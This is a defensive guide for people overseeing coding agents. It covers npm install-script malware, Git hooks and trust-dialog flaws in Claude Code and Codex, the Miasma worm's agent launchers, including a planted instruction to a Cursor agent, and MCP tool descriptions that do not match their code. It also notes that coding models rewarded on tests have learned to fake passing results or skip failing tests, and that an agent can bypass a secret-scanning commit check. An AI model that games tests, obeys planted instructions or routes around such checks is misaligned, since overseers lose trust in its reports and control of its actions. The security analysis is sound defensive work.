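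NVD's *CVE-2025-54313*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists four compromised versions of the package. Two of them, 10.1.6 and 10.1.7, were on the newest version line. The other two, 9.1.1 and 8.10.1, were on older lines, so projects that had stayed on an old line were also at risk. SafeDep's *eslint-config-prettier Compromised* mentions six versions but names the same four. Versions 10.1.8 and 10.1.9 were also suspected early on, which may explain the difference. The attacker also used the account to publish bad versions of four related packages, and maintainers of at least two other packages fell for the same campaign.

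SafeDep compared version 9.1.1 with the previous release and found that the attacker had added three things: an install script, a line in `package.json` to start it, and a 1.3-megabyte Windows program library. The library was nearly fifty times the size of the package's other fifteen files combined.

The names inside the package were misleading too. The attacker had named the library after node-gyp, the tool that npm uses to compile native code. Most of the install script was ordinary-looking code for tidying up log files. The line that launched the library was in a function whose name referred to logging disk space, so a reviewer who skimmed the function names would have taken the script for housekeeping.

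On Windows, the script started the library as soon as npm installed the package. CrowdStrike found that the library sent the user's npm settings file to the attacker. That file often holds access tokens, which can let the attacker publish packages in the victim's name. The library then installed a second program that targeted browser data. On macOS and Linux, the script ran but didn't launch anything.

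Kurmi (2025), in *Supply Chain Security Alert*, recounts that people noticed the attack when one GitHub user pointed out four new versions on npm with no corresponding change in the project's public repository, and another found that the package installed a Windows library. Gooding (2025), in *Active Supply Chain Attack*, reports that the attacker had never touched the repository, so reviewing the source code there would not have revealed the attack. The maintainer revoked the stolen token, marked the bad versions as deprecated and published clean ones.

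ReversingLabs, another security company, reports that the first malicious version appeared at 15:51 GMT and that all of them were gone by 18:40. Its researchers searched GitHub for the fingerprint of version 10.1.7 and found it in 46 lockfiles, including one in a Microsoft project. The number of infected machines is unknown, because a lockfile doesn't show whether anyone installed that version on a Windows machine, and the search could not count people who installed the package without publishing a lockfile. The US government added the incident to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities in January 2026, six months later.

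Some of those projects accepted the update without any human involvement. At a bike-sharing company, one bot proposed the update and another approved and merged it. Automated checks often run the project's tests before such a merge, but they have to install the dependencies first. ReversingLabs explains that the malicious code executes during installation, so a check meant to test whether the new version was safe to accept would run that code before the tests began.

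In this incident, installing the package did the harm, so checking later lint commands carefully would have been too late. The package's association with formatting made the installation look routine. A better test is whether the package needs to run code during installation to do its job. A package that compiles native code may have a good reason for an install script, but one that switches off a list of rules does not. npm 12 asks for approval of such scripts, and a request from a package like this is itself a warning.

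Attackers have used the names of linting tools to run malicious code since at least 2018. ESLint's *Postmortem for Malicious Packages Published on July 12th, 2018* (2018) describes an attacker who got into a maintainer's account, probably with a reused password, and published two ESLint packages with install scripts that tried to steal npm tokens. A user reported the second package 37 minutes after it appeared. In August 2026, OSV's *MAL-2026-15601* (2026) recorded a malicious package called `eslint-prettier-js`, whose install script fetched code from the internet and ran it. JFrog's *Hijacked npm Packages Use Novel VSCode Autorun and Blockchain Dead Drops* describes another attack, in which the malware started from an editor task named "eslint-check".

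Blocking install scripts would have stopped the July 2025 malware, but it has no effect on a package's ordinary files. ESLint runs eslint-config-prettier's JavaScript files when a project's settings import them, so the lint command also deserves some suspicion, especially on the first run after an update.

### Why the text of a test command can't make it safe

An overseer can learn some things from the text of a test command, such as which folder it covers or whether it points to an unusual settings file, and a harness can refuse odd options. But the purpose of a test runner is to run the project's code, and it does so however the command is worded. Even a command that names a single test file will run whatever code is in that file.

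A legitimate test may also need to do almost anything a program can do, such as create and delete files, start servers, open network connections or read credentials for test accounts. An overseer therefore can't list actions that a legitimate test would never take. The overseer also can't rely on the harness's own rules, because they don't apply to the programs that a command starts.

Many users let an agent edit project files without asking, because they can review the changes later, and run the tests without asking, because it runs them constantly. Each permission is reasonable by itself, but together they let the agent write any program into a test file and run it with all the access the test process has, even if the rest of the allowlist forbids what that program does.

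A test command can do damage even if the agent intends no harm. Suppose the agent writes a test that empties a database table before each run, which is normal practice, but the developer's machine is connected to the real database. Running the test would delete real data, and any approval prompt would have shown only the usual test command.

Reading the changes before each run helps if the changes are small. The overseer would need to read the tests, `conftest.py`, the runner's settings, the test entry in `package.json`, and the product code, which the tests also execute. In a long session this means a full code review before every run, and few people will do it. It is more practical to limit what the test process can reach, for example by running it in a sandbox with no real credentials, and then let the agent run tests freely.

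### "Tests passed" is a label too

After a test run, the overseer usually reads a short summary, and often only the agent's statement that everything passed. Project files can also affect the reported result. pytest uses hooks to configure itself, find tests, run them and report the outcome, and a project can define its own versions of many of these hooks in `conftest.py`. Projects use them to add details to a report or to treat a known failure as expected, but they can also make a failing test appear as a pass.

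Developers often train coding models by rewarding them when a set of tests passes, and some models have learned to change what the test runner reports instead of fixing the code. An agent can also get a passing result more simply, by deleting a failing test, marking it to be skipped, or loosening it until it accepts the wrong answer. Some of these edits are proper maintenance, such as deleting a test for a feature the user asked the agent to remove, so the edit alone doesn't prove bad faith.

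pytest has an option that prints the names of the active plugins, which can reveal an unexpected one. But pytest has to load the plugins to print the list, so this is a way to investigate a result, and it is no use as a precaution.

A stronger check is to copy the agent's product code into a fresh checkout, keep the tests and settings from before the session, and run the tests there. If a test passed in the agent's folder but fails in the clean one, the overseer can start by investigating that test. The overseer can also compare the number of tests with the earlier number, since a summary of 200 passes looks fine even if there used to be 240 tests.

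This check has two limits. Old tests can't cover a new feature, so somebody still has to read the tests the agent wrote for it. And with pytest, the product code normally runs in the same process as the test runner, where it could in principle interfere with the report. A clean run is therefore good evidence against a shortcut but weaker evidence against a determined attempt to deceive.

### Go's rule that building must not run the code

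Go is designed not to execute any of a program's code while building it. *How Go Mitigates Supply Chain Attacks* (Valsorda, 2022) calls it an explicit security goal that neither fetching nor building code will execute it, even if the code is malicious. If a module (Go's unit of published code) makes `go build` execute arbitrary code, the Go security team treats that as a vulnerability and usually fixes it in private. Go's security policy reserves private fixes for violations of properties that the project has committed to. In Cargo, running a package's code during a build is a documented feature.

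The command's name is more informative as a result. An overseer who approves `go build` on a stranger's project can expect it to compile the code and do nothing else with it. Valsorda explains that the project's own files fix the version of every dependency, and that only two commands, `go get` and `go mod tidy`, change those versions. A malicious new release of a library can't reach a project until somebody requests the update, so an ordinary build can't bring it in.

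The rule creates extra work, some of it for package authors. Many projects need generated code, for instance to turn a description of a data format into Go source. In Rust, a build script can do this on the user's machine. For Go, Pike proposed a separate command in *Go generate*, which runs the generators named in source file comments. The package author is supposed to run `go generate` and publish the generated files with the package, since `go build` never runs it. This separation helps an overseer know to examine `go generate` calls, though their text needn't mention any of the programs they will start.

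The rule against running code during a build is hard for Go's maintainers to enforce. A Go program can include C code through a feature called cgo, and its source can pass options to the C compiler. Some compilers have an option that loads a plugin, which runs code during the build. After the first such flaw, in 2018, the maintainers introduced a list of permitted options. Mattermost's *Go fixes its 7th code execution bug in the same feature* reports that by version 1.22.3 the list had grown from 41 entries to 172, and researchers had found six ways around it. Juho Forsén, who wrote the article, predicted that there would be others, partly because nobody controls all the compilers that Go has to work with.

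Forsén then found another flaw, and the Go team announced a fix in April in a message that Coopersmith (2026) forwarded to a security mailing list. A crafted input file for SWIG, a tool that connects programs written in different languages, could run code during a build if it had a file name that cgo trusted. The maintainers fixed the flaw by disallowing such names. Downloading modules from unusual sources could also run code on machines that had the version-control program Mercurial, according to OSV's *GO-2026-4338* (2026).

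The rule fails from time to time, and each failure gets fixed. For an overseer, that is still much better than a tool that runs build scripts on purpose, provided the version of Go is recent. Go's security team strongly recommends building untrusted code in a sandbox. Forsén suggests turning cgo off in projects that don't use it, which removes the feature behind most of these flaws.

The promise is also only about running code, so the security team doesn't treat it as a vulnerability if a build copies the contents of a local file into its output or error messages. An agent that builds a stranger's program and then uploads the result could send out a private file even if none of the stranger's code ran. The promise doesn't cover a machine on which an attacker can already set environment variables or add programs to the search path.

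Most importantly, the rule doesn't cover running the code. Running `go test` on an attacker's tests is outside the Go security team's threat model, because the command is meant to run them. Any package in the build can also include code that runs when the program starts, whether or not a test calls it. *GoSurf (2024)* examines how attackers can use Go dependencies to hide and execute code, and describes the subject as overlooked.

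Valsorda concedes that people usually fetch code in order to run it soon afterwards, so the rule mainly slows attackers down. It fully protects only against code that never runs, such as a Windows-only dependency in a program that someone builds and runs on a Mac. Coding agents seldom leave much time between building and running code, since they tend to build and test within the same minute. An overseer can still use the rule by letting the agent build an unfamiliar Go project freely and stopping it at the first `go test`, which would run the project's code.

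## Judging whether to open a project or run Git in it

A project's code can run before anyone types a command, when a developer opens the folder in an editor or starts an agent there. An overseer then has no command to review, as they would when approving a build or a test run. Most developers think of opening a folder as a way of reading it, so many editors and harnesses show a *trust dialog* on the first visit, which asks whether the user trusts the folder's contents. A yes usually applies to later visits too.

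### What can start when a folder opens

Four kinds of project settings can start code at this point, and each has an ordinary use:

- An editor task is a saved command, such as one that builds the project. Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's widely used editor, reads tasks from a folder called `.vscode`, and a project can mark a task to run when the folder opens.
- An agent hook belongs to the harness and runs, for example, at the start of a session. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, mention formatting a file after every edit as a common use. Teams like hooks because the harness runs them every time, whatever the model decides.
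- A tool server is often a program on the developer's own machine. If the project's settings list an MCP server of this kind, the harness starts it along with the session, so its code runs even if the agent never uses its tools.
- An environment setting is a named value that programs read when they start, such as the address of a server. It may contain no command at all and still change what an ordinary program does or where it sends data.

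Teams keep these settings in the repository so that a new colleague gets the same setup as everyone else. But anyone who can commit to the repository can change them, and Donenfeld and Vanunu point out that reviewers tend to treat such files as metadata and check them less carefully than code.

According to SafeDep's *Configuration Files That Run Code*, an overseer can judge any settings file, even one for a tool they have never used, by finding out what event makes the tool read the file, what safeguards apply before anything runs, and whether the file's format can hold a command. A settings file that contains a command is as dangerous as an install script if the tool reads the file on opening and runs the command without asking.

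### Why a commit can run code that a clone did not

Git has its own hooks, which are programs in a hooks folder that Git commands can run even though the text of the command doesn't include them. According to Git's manual, one hook can check a change before a commit and stop the commit. Others run after a switch to another branch, before a push, or after a merge, including the merge in a `git pull`. One type runs with any Git command that updates a branch or another reference.

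Git keeps a repository's history, settings and, by default, hooks in `.git`. Cloning copies the history but not the settings or hooks. According to the security note in Git's docs, this is why it is generally safe to clone a stranger's repository and look through its log. The name `git clone` is therefore a fair guide to what the command does. Git can run a hook at the end of a clone, but that hook normally comes from the user's own machine.

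An archive of a whole repository is different because it includes the sender's `.git` folder, with its settings and hooks. Jeff King, a Git developer, wrote that it is "absolutely not safe" to run Git commands in an untrusted repository that arrived this way. This includes commands that only display information. Sonar, a company that makes code-checking tools, showed that `git status` could start a program named in the repository's settings. It also found that many terminal prompts that display Git information ran such commands automatically, so entering the folder was enough to start the program. The experimental harness of Fan and colleagues let `git status` run without approval. That is reasonable in the user's own project but dangerous in a stranger's unpacked archive, even though the command text is the same.

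A fresh clone has no active hooks, but a later change can activate some. Git has a setting that tells it to look for hooks in another folder. Bjarmason, who wrote the setting, explained in *hooks* that a user could apply it "after the fact" to all of their repositories, and planned to use it to manage hooks centrally on a server. The folder can also be an ordinary one in the project, in which case its files come with the clone.

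This makes Git hooks a good example of a delayed effect. Suppose a project stores a hook script among its files so that the whole team runs the same checks:

1. The agent clones the project. The script arrives with the other files, and Git ignores it.
2. While setting the project up, the agent runs a command that points Git to the script's folder. The only effect is one changed line in Git's settings.
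3. Two days later the agent asks to run `git commit`. Git runs the script first.

The commit command looks the same after the setting changes. From then on, anyone who edits the script changes what every commit runs, without having to touch the setting again. A colleague's edit can arrive with the next pull, or the agent can edit the script itself.

An overseer has the best chance of catching this at the second step, because that step turns a stored file into a program that Git will run. By the third step, the call itself contains nothing objectionable. The overseer should treat a change to Git's settings as permission for future commands, and read whatever the new setting points to. Most such changes will be harmless, since many teams share their hooks this way.

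Checking the hooks folder no longer shows everything a commit would run. According to GitHub's *Highlights from Git 2.54* (2026), since April 2026 users can also define hooks in Git's settings files, for one repository, one user or the whole machine, and several hooks can run at the same event. The release also added `git hook list`, which shows the hooks configured for an event and where each comes from. A script in the hooks folder still works and runs last.

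Telling the agent to commit without hooks gives only partial protection. Git's option for this skips the main check before a commit, but Git still runs the hook that prepares the commit message. The skipped check may also be a scanner that keeps passwords out of the repository. An agent whose commit fails such a check could use the option to get the commit through, so an overseer who sees the option in a command should ask why it is there.

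### What Claude Code's trust dialog covered

In 2025, Donenfeld and Vanunu of the security company Check Point examined what a project's settings could do in Claude Code before or just after the user answered the trust dialog. They found three flaws and reported them to Anthropic one after another.

The researchers first tested agent hooks. According to the dialog at that time, Claude Code might execute files "with your permission". Claude Code asked before running shell commands during a session, so they expected it to ask before running a hook too. They wrote a harmless hook that opened the calculator at the start of a session, started Claude Code in the project and accepted the dialog. The calculator opened immediately, because answering yes to a general question about the folder had counted as permission for every hook in it.

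Anthropic responded with a more explicit dialog, which also mentioned that commands in the project's list of tool servers might run. The researchers then looked for a way around it and found that a project's settings could approve its own tool servers in advance, a convenience for teams that share them. When they used this feature, the server's command ran as soon as Claude Code started, and the calculator appeared on top of the still unanswered dialog. This flaw is CVE-2025-59536.

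The last flaw, CVE-2026-21852, could be exploited without running any project code. A project could change the environment setting that determined where Claude Code sent its requests. Claude Code sent several requests before the user had answered the dialog, and each contained the user's API key, the secret that identifies a paying account, so a malicious project could have sent the key to an attacker's server. The researchers showed that a stolen key also gave access to files that other developers had stored in the same workspace. The service didn't let users download uploaded files, but the researchers got around this by asking Claude to make a copy, which they could download.

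| What a project could do | Reported | Fixed | Anthropic's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run hooks as soon as the user accepted the dialog | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | A clearer warning |
| Start tool servers before the user answered (CVE-2025-59536) | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | No server starts before the user approves |
| Obtain the API key before the user answered (CVE-2026-21852) | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | No requests go out before the user accepts |

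The blog post *git clone && Enjoy Your New Backdoor* (2026) gives 1.0.87 as the version that fixed the hooks flaw, though it dates the fix to September 2025. By Check Point's dates, any 2026 version of Claude Code should have all three fixes.

Anthropic fixed the problems with the tool servers and the API key by changing what Claude Code does before the user answers the dialog. For the hooks, it changed only the text the user reads, and accepting the dialog still approves all of them. SafeDep adds that since version 2.1.0 Claude Code has run session-start hooks without printing anything, so a user who accepted the dialog months ago has no regular reminder that the hooks exist.

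### How Codex separated the project from its hooks

OpenAI separated the decision to trust a project in Codex from the decision to trust its hooks. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) traces the change through three versions. Version 0.122.0 stopped loading hooks from projects that the user hadn't trusted. Version 0.129.0 skipped each hook until the user had reviewed it, even in a trusted project. Version 0.131.0 added a full review screen at startup.

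The user reviews the hook's exact definition, which is the entry in the settings file that names the command and the event. OpenAI's *Hooks* explains that Codex records a hash of the approved definition. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and in practice it changes whenever the text does. If a colleague's update adds a hook or alters an existing definition, the hook's hash won't match an approved one, and Codex skips the hook until the user has reviewed it. Hooks that come with plugins go through the same review.

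This covers changes made to settings after the user accepts a trust dialog, which a single dialog would miss. According to SafeDep, Google's Gemini CLI also warns again when a hook's command changes. SafeDep found in 2026 that Claude Code did not.

The hash doesn't cover the files that a definition refers to. Many hooks just run a script in the project. If someone rewrites that script, the definition and its hash stay the same, and Codex runs the new script under the old approval. An overseer reviewing a hook therefore has to read the script too, and read it again whenever it changes. Hooks that run a standard program with fixed options are easier to approve because they have no project script to change.

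The review has two exceptions. Codex trusts hooks that an organization's administrators have installed, and users can't turn these off in the hook browser. OpenAI also provides an option that skips the review for a single run, meant for automation that has already checked its hooks some other way. An overseer who sees that option in a command should find out who checked the hooks.

A review of hooks also covers only hooks. In August 2026, Datadog Security Labs reported that other project settings could still run code in both Codex and Claude Code after the user trusted a project but before they entered a prompt. It advises users to treat trusting a project like running its setup script. A user who wouldn't run a stranger's setup script on a particular machine shouldn't open the stranger's project in an agent on that machine either.

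### Fake job interviews

Attackers were already exploiting the trust dialog in editors. Microsoft (2026) describes a campaign called Contagious Interview, which has been active since at least December 2022. The attackers pose as recruiters for cryptocurrency or AI companies, hold realistic technical interviews and ask candidates to work on a coding project. In earlier versions, the candidate had to run a malicious npm package. In more recent ones, the candidate only had to open the project in VS Code and accept the trust dialog. An editor task then fetched a backdoor, which gave the attackers continuing access.

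The backdoors searched for passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, cloud credentials and signing keys. Some also recorded keystrokes, the clipboard and the screen. A candidate who wants the job has a strong reason to accept the dialog, and refusing to open the assignment would end the interview. A developer who handed the assignment to an agent would be under the same pressure.

The infection can spread to other people through the candidate's own work, according to Trend Micro's *Void Dokkaebi Uses Fake Job Interview Lure to Spread Malware*, which attributes this activity to a group aligned with North Korea. File browsers usually hide the `.vscode` folder, so a developer who reuses part of the assignment may commit the malicious task along with it. A colleague who clones that repository then sees a trust dialog for a project by someone they know.

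The attackers also used remote access to a victim's computer to add code to the victim's repositories by hand. They favored settings files that linters and build tools run as code, and placed the added code so far to the right that a reviewer would have to scroll to see it. They then replaced the latest commit with an altered one that kept the original author, date and message. Someone who avoided VS Code could still run the malware by building the project or, in some cases, checking it with ESLint.

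In March 2026 Trend Micro searched public code-hosting sites and found this added code in more than 750 repositories. It also found 523 malicious task files, of which 392 downloaded malware and 131 launched malware disguised as a font or an image. The figures don't show how many people fell for a fake interview, because one victim can account for many repositories and some of the repositories belonged to the attackers. They also leave out private repositories and any that their owners had already cleaned. Four repositories of Neutralinojs, an open-source project with 8,400 stars on GitHub, carried the malicious code for three days before anyone noticed.

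Trend Micro recommends blocking forced overwrites of a repository's history and requiring cryptographic signatures on commits, which the attackers' tool couldn't forge. It also warns against relying on scans in automated build systems. The malware stays inactive when it detects such a system, so a clean scan there is little evidence that a developer's laptop is clean.

### Miasma and its seven launchers

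The Miasma worm combined several of these methods in June 2026. The security company Tenable counts at least 89 npm packages that the worm compromised in three waves between 1 and 5 June. Miasma belongs to the same family as the install-time worm Shai-Hulud, but its third wave added files aimed at coding agents and editors. Tenable traces the campaign to a developer's stolen credential, which had been in criminals' logs for seven weeks.

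SafeDep examined one infected repository, mantine-datatable, in detail. The attacker had added a single commit under the name of GitHub's own automation, with a title about updating dependencies. The commit put a 4.3-megabyte program into a folder that normally holds GitHub settings, and changed or added five small files as launchers for it. Two other repositories in the campaign had launchers for two more tools. All seven launchers ran the same program, which stole cloud, npm and GitHub credentials and uploaded them to public repositories the attacker had created.

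| Tool | What started the program | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Starting a session | Trust dialog |
| Gemini CLI | Starting a session | Trust dialog, and a new warning if the command changes |
| VS Code | Opening the folder | Trust dialog |
| Cursor | The agent following a planted instruction | The agent's own judgment |
| npm | Running the tests | Nothing in npm |
| Composer, for PHP packages | Installing dependencies | Nothing in Composer |
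| Bundler, for Ruby packages | Any Bundler command that reads the project's package list | Nothing in Bundler |

The last three tools have no trust dialog. If an agent runs one of them, the harness may still ask for approval, but the overseer would see only a routine command such as `npm test`. npm 12's block on install scripts would not have helped, since it does not apply to the project's own scripts.

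The Cursor launcher was a plain English instruction for the agent to run the program as part of setting up the project. The stated reason was that the editor needed it. A reviewer who looks only for commands in settings files could easily skip a page of advice to the agent, even though an agent with shell access may act on it.

Accounts of these attacks differ on how much protection the dialogs gave. Fogel (2026), in *Your agents answer to Hades*, reports that a successor worm reached 73 Microsoft repositories the same month and that several of its hooks ran with no prompt. For Miasma, SafeDep reports that Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code did show a prompt on a first visit, but that none appeared in two situations. One was a pull that brought the malicious commit into a folder the user had already trusted. The other was running Claude Code without an interactive session, as scripts do,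 which turns the trust check off. The first situation would be the normal one for a maintainer of an infected project, so familiar repositories need checking as well as strangers' repositories.

The worm could also reach beyond the infected project. According to Tenable, it searched the developer's home folder for the settings of AI tools and added a hook to those it found, so that later sessions would start the malware too. Deleting the infected project would leave the hook in place, so even a session in a clean project could start the malware.

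SafeDep lists 121 affected repositories. Its second scan, eight days after the infection, found that most were still distributing the malware, so the fact that a repository is still on GitHub is no evidence that anybody has checked it.

### What to read before trusting a project

The safest time to inspect a project is before any editor or agent has opened it. The hosting site's web page will do, or a simple text viewer. The overseer can then work through these steps:

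1. Find out how the project arrived. If it came as an archive with a `.git` folder inside, don't run Git there. Clone it from its original source instead, if there is one.
2. Look in the hidden folders that belong to tools, such as `.vscode`, `.claude`, `.codex`, `.gemini`, `.cursor` and `.devcontainer`, and in the list of tool servers, `.mcp.json`. Note every command, every environment value and anything that starts automatically.
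3. Read the project's instructions to agents, and treat a request to run something as if it were a command.
4. Check the package files for scripts, as for an install or a test run.
5. Open every file that these settings refer to. Turn on line wrapping, so that nothing can sit off to the right. A huge or unreadable file behind a short setup command is reason enough to stop.
6. Make sure that the version on the disk is the one that was inspected, and look at changes to these files again after each pull.

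In a team's own repository, the last step matters most. Nobody will reread every settings file every day, but a team can require a second person to approve any change to them. Trend Micro goes further and suggests keeping the `.vscode` folder out of repositories. That would stop malicious tasks from spreading through new commits, but teams would lose the shared settings that many of them want.

These steps will catch a known pattern such as Miasma's, whose launchers were short and readable. They can't show that a project is safe, because missing a single hiding place is enough to miss an attack. Datadog Security Labs publishes a search for suspicious settings but presents its results only as places to start looking. Any program can interpret an environment value in its own way, and an ordinary-looking setting can lead to a file the search didn't cover.

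A repository may contain nothing suspicious. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* reports a demonstration in which an agent, while trying to fix an error, exposed the machine by running a setup step from the project's documentation. The trust dialog played no part because the agent made that decision later, during its work.

For an unfamiliar project, it is more useful to consider what the code could reach if the inspection missed something. Microsoft advises doing interview assignments in a separate environment, such as a virtual machine that keeps nothing after it shuts down, and never on a work computer with access to production systems. A separate environment also makes sense for a sample from a new supplier, an unknown project that needs debugging, or any repository too large to inspect. A developer may reasonably skip this precaution for a small project after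 reading every file, or for a team repository with controlled changes.

The environment protects only what is outside it, so it should have no access to the user's home folder, password manager, cloud accounts or credentials for publishing code. An agent usually needs an API key to reach its model, and Check Point's third flaw shows why this should be a separate key with a low spending limit and no access to colleagues' files. To keep any of the work, the developer can copy out specific source files after reading them and leave the settings folders behind.

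If somebody has already trusted a malicious project on an ordinary machine, closing the folder doesn't undo any damage. SafeDep advises treating the machine as exposed and replacing every credential the session could reach, starting with GitHub tokens, npm tokens and cloud keys. The developer should also check other recently opened projects and the agent settings in the home folder, without starting the agent.

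## Judging a call to a third-party tool

Agents also call tools on MCP servers, for example to query a database, send email or search the web. Most people install such a server because they want its tools, though a project's settings can also start one without the user asking. The agent decides when to call the tools, and the overseer sees less of each call than they would of a shell command.

### What the agent can read about a tool

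A server gives the harness a list of its tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which sets out the arguments the tool accepts. The model chooses tools by reading these entries. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model can't read the tools' code while it plans.

The call is short. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind the standard, gives a sample request in which the harness names a tool called "search" and passes one argument, the word "otters". The rest identifies the protocol version and the program making the call. An overseer can tell from this what the agent wants to look up, but not where the server will search or whether it will keep a copy of the query, because those depend on code that nobody in the conversation has seen.

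Server authors get the argument format right, probably because software can check it. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) started 195 randomly chosen servers and found no serious errors in the schemas of their 2,766 tools. Checking a tool's description is much harder because someone has to compare the English with the code.

For a server that runs on the user's own machine, an overseer could in principle make that comparison. The typical server in Afsar's sample had eight tools, though one had 300. But Afsar found that 49.7% of the 24,135 servers in the official registry in August 2026 were available only as hosted services. Their code runs on the operator's computers, where the user can't inspect it, and the operator can replace it between calls without the user installing anything.

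### A definition of the mismatch

Shi and colleagues call the problem *description-code inconsistency* and define it formally. They treat a tool T as a pair (D, C). D is everything the model can see, which means the name, the schema and the description, and C is the code. The Greek letter Φ (phi) stands for the tool's functionality, the job it performs. Ψ (psi) stands for its effects on the environment, such as changed files or data sent elsewhere. The subscript "claim" marks what D states or implies, and "act" marks what C really does. The definition is:

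DCI(T) := (Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) ∨ (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)

The sign ∨ means "or", and ⊈ means "is not contained in". A tool is inconsistent if its claimed job differs from its actual job, or if it has an effect missing from its description.

The definition is stricter about a tool's job than about its effects. Any difference between the described job and the actual one counts as a mismatch, including a feature that the author advertised but never built. An effect counts only if the description leaves it out, so a description that warns of a file change that never happens still passes. This suits an overseer, because an unnecessary warning does them little harm.

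Shi and colleagues divide inconsistencies into seven subtypes and illustrate them all with a file-search tool:

| Subtype | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | Search local files by name | Also searches cloud storage and adds the matches |
| Overclaimed functionality | Search local and cloud files by name | Searches local files only |
| Misclaimed functionality | Search local files by name | Deletes the named file |
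| Ambiguous functionality | Process local files | Searches local files by name |
| Resource overconsumption | Search local files by name | Builds an index of the whole disk first |
| State mutation | Search local files by name | Gives every user of the machine full access to the folder, then searches it |
| Data leakage | Search local files by name | Also uploads the query to a remote server |

The last three are the undeclared side effects. Every program uses some processor time, so resource use counts as one only when it is undisclosed and exceeds a set threshold. In all three cases the search returns the right files, so neither the agent nor the overseer could learn about the side effect from the result.

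Shi and colleagues found real tools with similar faults. One was described as a weather forecast tool but fetched exchange rates. An "echo" tool, which should only have repeated a message, added a secret key from the server's environment to its reply. Another was described as converting a local PDF file, but it uploaded the file to an outside service to do so.

Overclaiming often only wastes a call, but it can do harm when a description claims a safeguard that the code lacks. According to its description, one tool asked for the user's explicit approval before it submitted an order to a trading exchange, but its code submitted the order immediately. An overseer who believed the description might well have approved the call, expecting a chance to stop the order at the next step. Another tool was described as running database queries "safely", but it ran whatever it received and saved the changes.

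A tool's description can be inconsistent with its code without any bad faith. Some developers, for example, describe features they plan to add later. Shi and colleagues therefore distinguish inconsistency from *tool poisoning*, in which an attacker puts instructions to the model in a tool's description. A poisoned description can match the tool's code, so a check for inconsistency may miss it.

### How common mismatches are

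Shi and colleagues extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 public MCP servers written in Python, and 2,170 of the tools had no description. The Python software for building servers can take the description from a comment in the code, and some developers may not have realized that leaving out the comment would leave the tool undescribed.

That left 17,030 tools to audit. An automated checker flagged 1,907 of them as inconsistent, or 11.2% of the audited tools and 9.9% of all tools. It flagged at least one tool in 775 servers, or 35%.

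Overclaiming was the most common subtype, at 35.4% of the inconsistent tools. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8%, or about 470 tools, roughly one in 36 of those the checker audited. The number of tools with undeclared side effects is higher than this, because the study counted each tool only under its main problem. The trading tool and the database tool both had undeclared side effects as well as overclaimed safeguards.

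Inconsistent tools also tend to cluster on the same servers. The 183 servers with three or more accounted for 60% of all cases. Shi and colleagues suggest that tools on one server share their author's habits and templates. So an overseer who catches one misdescribed tool has good reason to doubt the others on that server, even if they look unrelated.

### How the checker asks its question

DCIChecker first gathers the code behind a tool, following calls to other functions in the same project up to three levels deep, and lists sensitive operations such as network requests. It never runs the code. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in this study, then compares the code with the tool's description.

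Language models' answers tend to follow the way a question is framed, so DCIChecker uses one prompt to ask whether the description and the code are consistent and another to ask whether they are inconsistent. If both answers agree, down to the subtype, the checker accepts the result. Otherwise, it uses a third prompt to give the model the reasoning from both sides and have it arbitrate. The model must examine the code and description independently before deciding whether the alleged mismatch is real or a quibble.

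Shi and colleagues tested the design on 400 real tools they labelled by hand. The model found 47% of the inconsistent tools with only the first prompt. With only the second, it found all of them, but about a fifth of the tools it flagged were consistent. The full procedure found 97% of the inconsistent tools, and 96% of the tools it flagged were inconsistent. It needed arbitration for 153 of the 400 tools.

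The natural way to hand this job to an agent is to ask, "Does this server match its documentation?" That wording is close to the first prompt, which left more than half the problems undetected. Asking the opposite question as well takes one more request.

### Why 97% recall is too high

The 97% figure is the checker's *recall*, the share of all inconsistent tools that it finds. It depends heavily on how Shi and colleagues chose the 400 tools. They picked 200 at random from those the checker had flagged and 200 from those it had passed. On inspection, 8 of the flagged tools were consistent and 5 of the passed tools were inconsistent. The sample therefore contained 192 + 5 = 197 inconsistent tools, of which the checker had found 192, or 97.5%.

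Among the audited tools, however, the checker passed nearly eight for every one it flagged. Each miss in the sample therefore represents many more tools than each correct flag does. Applying the error rates to the real numbers gives a different picture:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Audited tools | 1,907 | 17,030 − 1,907 = 15,123 |
| Inconsistent in the sample | 192 of 200 (96%) | 5 of 200 (2.5%) |
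| Estimated inconsistent tools | 1,907 × 0.96 ≈ 1,831 | 15,123 × 0.025 ≈ 378 |

The checker found 1,831 inconsistent tools and missed an estimated 378, for an estimated total of 2,209. Its recall on the audited tools is therefore about 83% (1,831 ÷ 2,209). With this estimate, the share of inconsistent tools rises from 11.2% to about 13% (2,209 ÷ 17,030).

These estimates are uncertain because they are based on only five misses. A standard 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 0.8% to 5.7%. That would put the share of inconsistent tools between 11.5% and 16%, and recall between 68% and 94%, which is below 97% even at the top of the range.

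The 96% precision doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on the flagged tools. A flag from this checker is therefore strong evidence of a mismatch. A pass is weaker evidence, but it lowers the chance of a mismatch from about 13% to about 2.5%. A user whose agent has 40 tools that all passed should expect about one of them to be misdescribed.

General security scanners are a poor substitute for checking a tool's description against its code. Of the 197 inconsistent tools, Snyk's Agent Scan, which looks for risks in agents and MCP servers, raised a serious alert on 50. Semgrep, which looks for dangerous patterns in code, flagged five. The comparison favors DCIChecker, since 192 of the 197 tools were included because it had flagged them, and the other programs have different purposes. But an overseer shouldn't take a clean security scan as confirmation that a tool's description is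 right.

The study also covers only Python, which accounts for nearly 40% of working MCP servers. And checking the code can't show what an outside service does with the data the code sends it.

### Four hints and what they are worth

MCP also has a more compact way to describe a tool's behavior. Since March 2025 a server's author has been able to attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool. The protocol's maintainers explain them on the Model Context Protocol blog:

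| Hint | Question | Assumption if the author leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Can its changes destroy something, as opposed to only adding? | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the call with the same arguments? | No |
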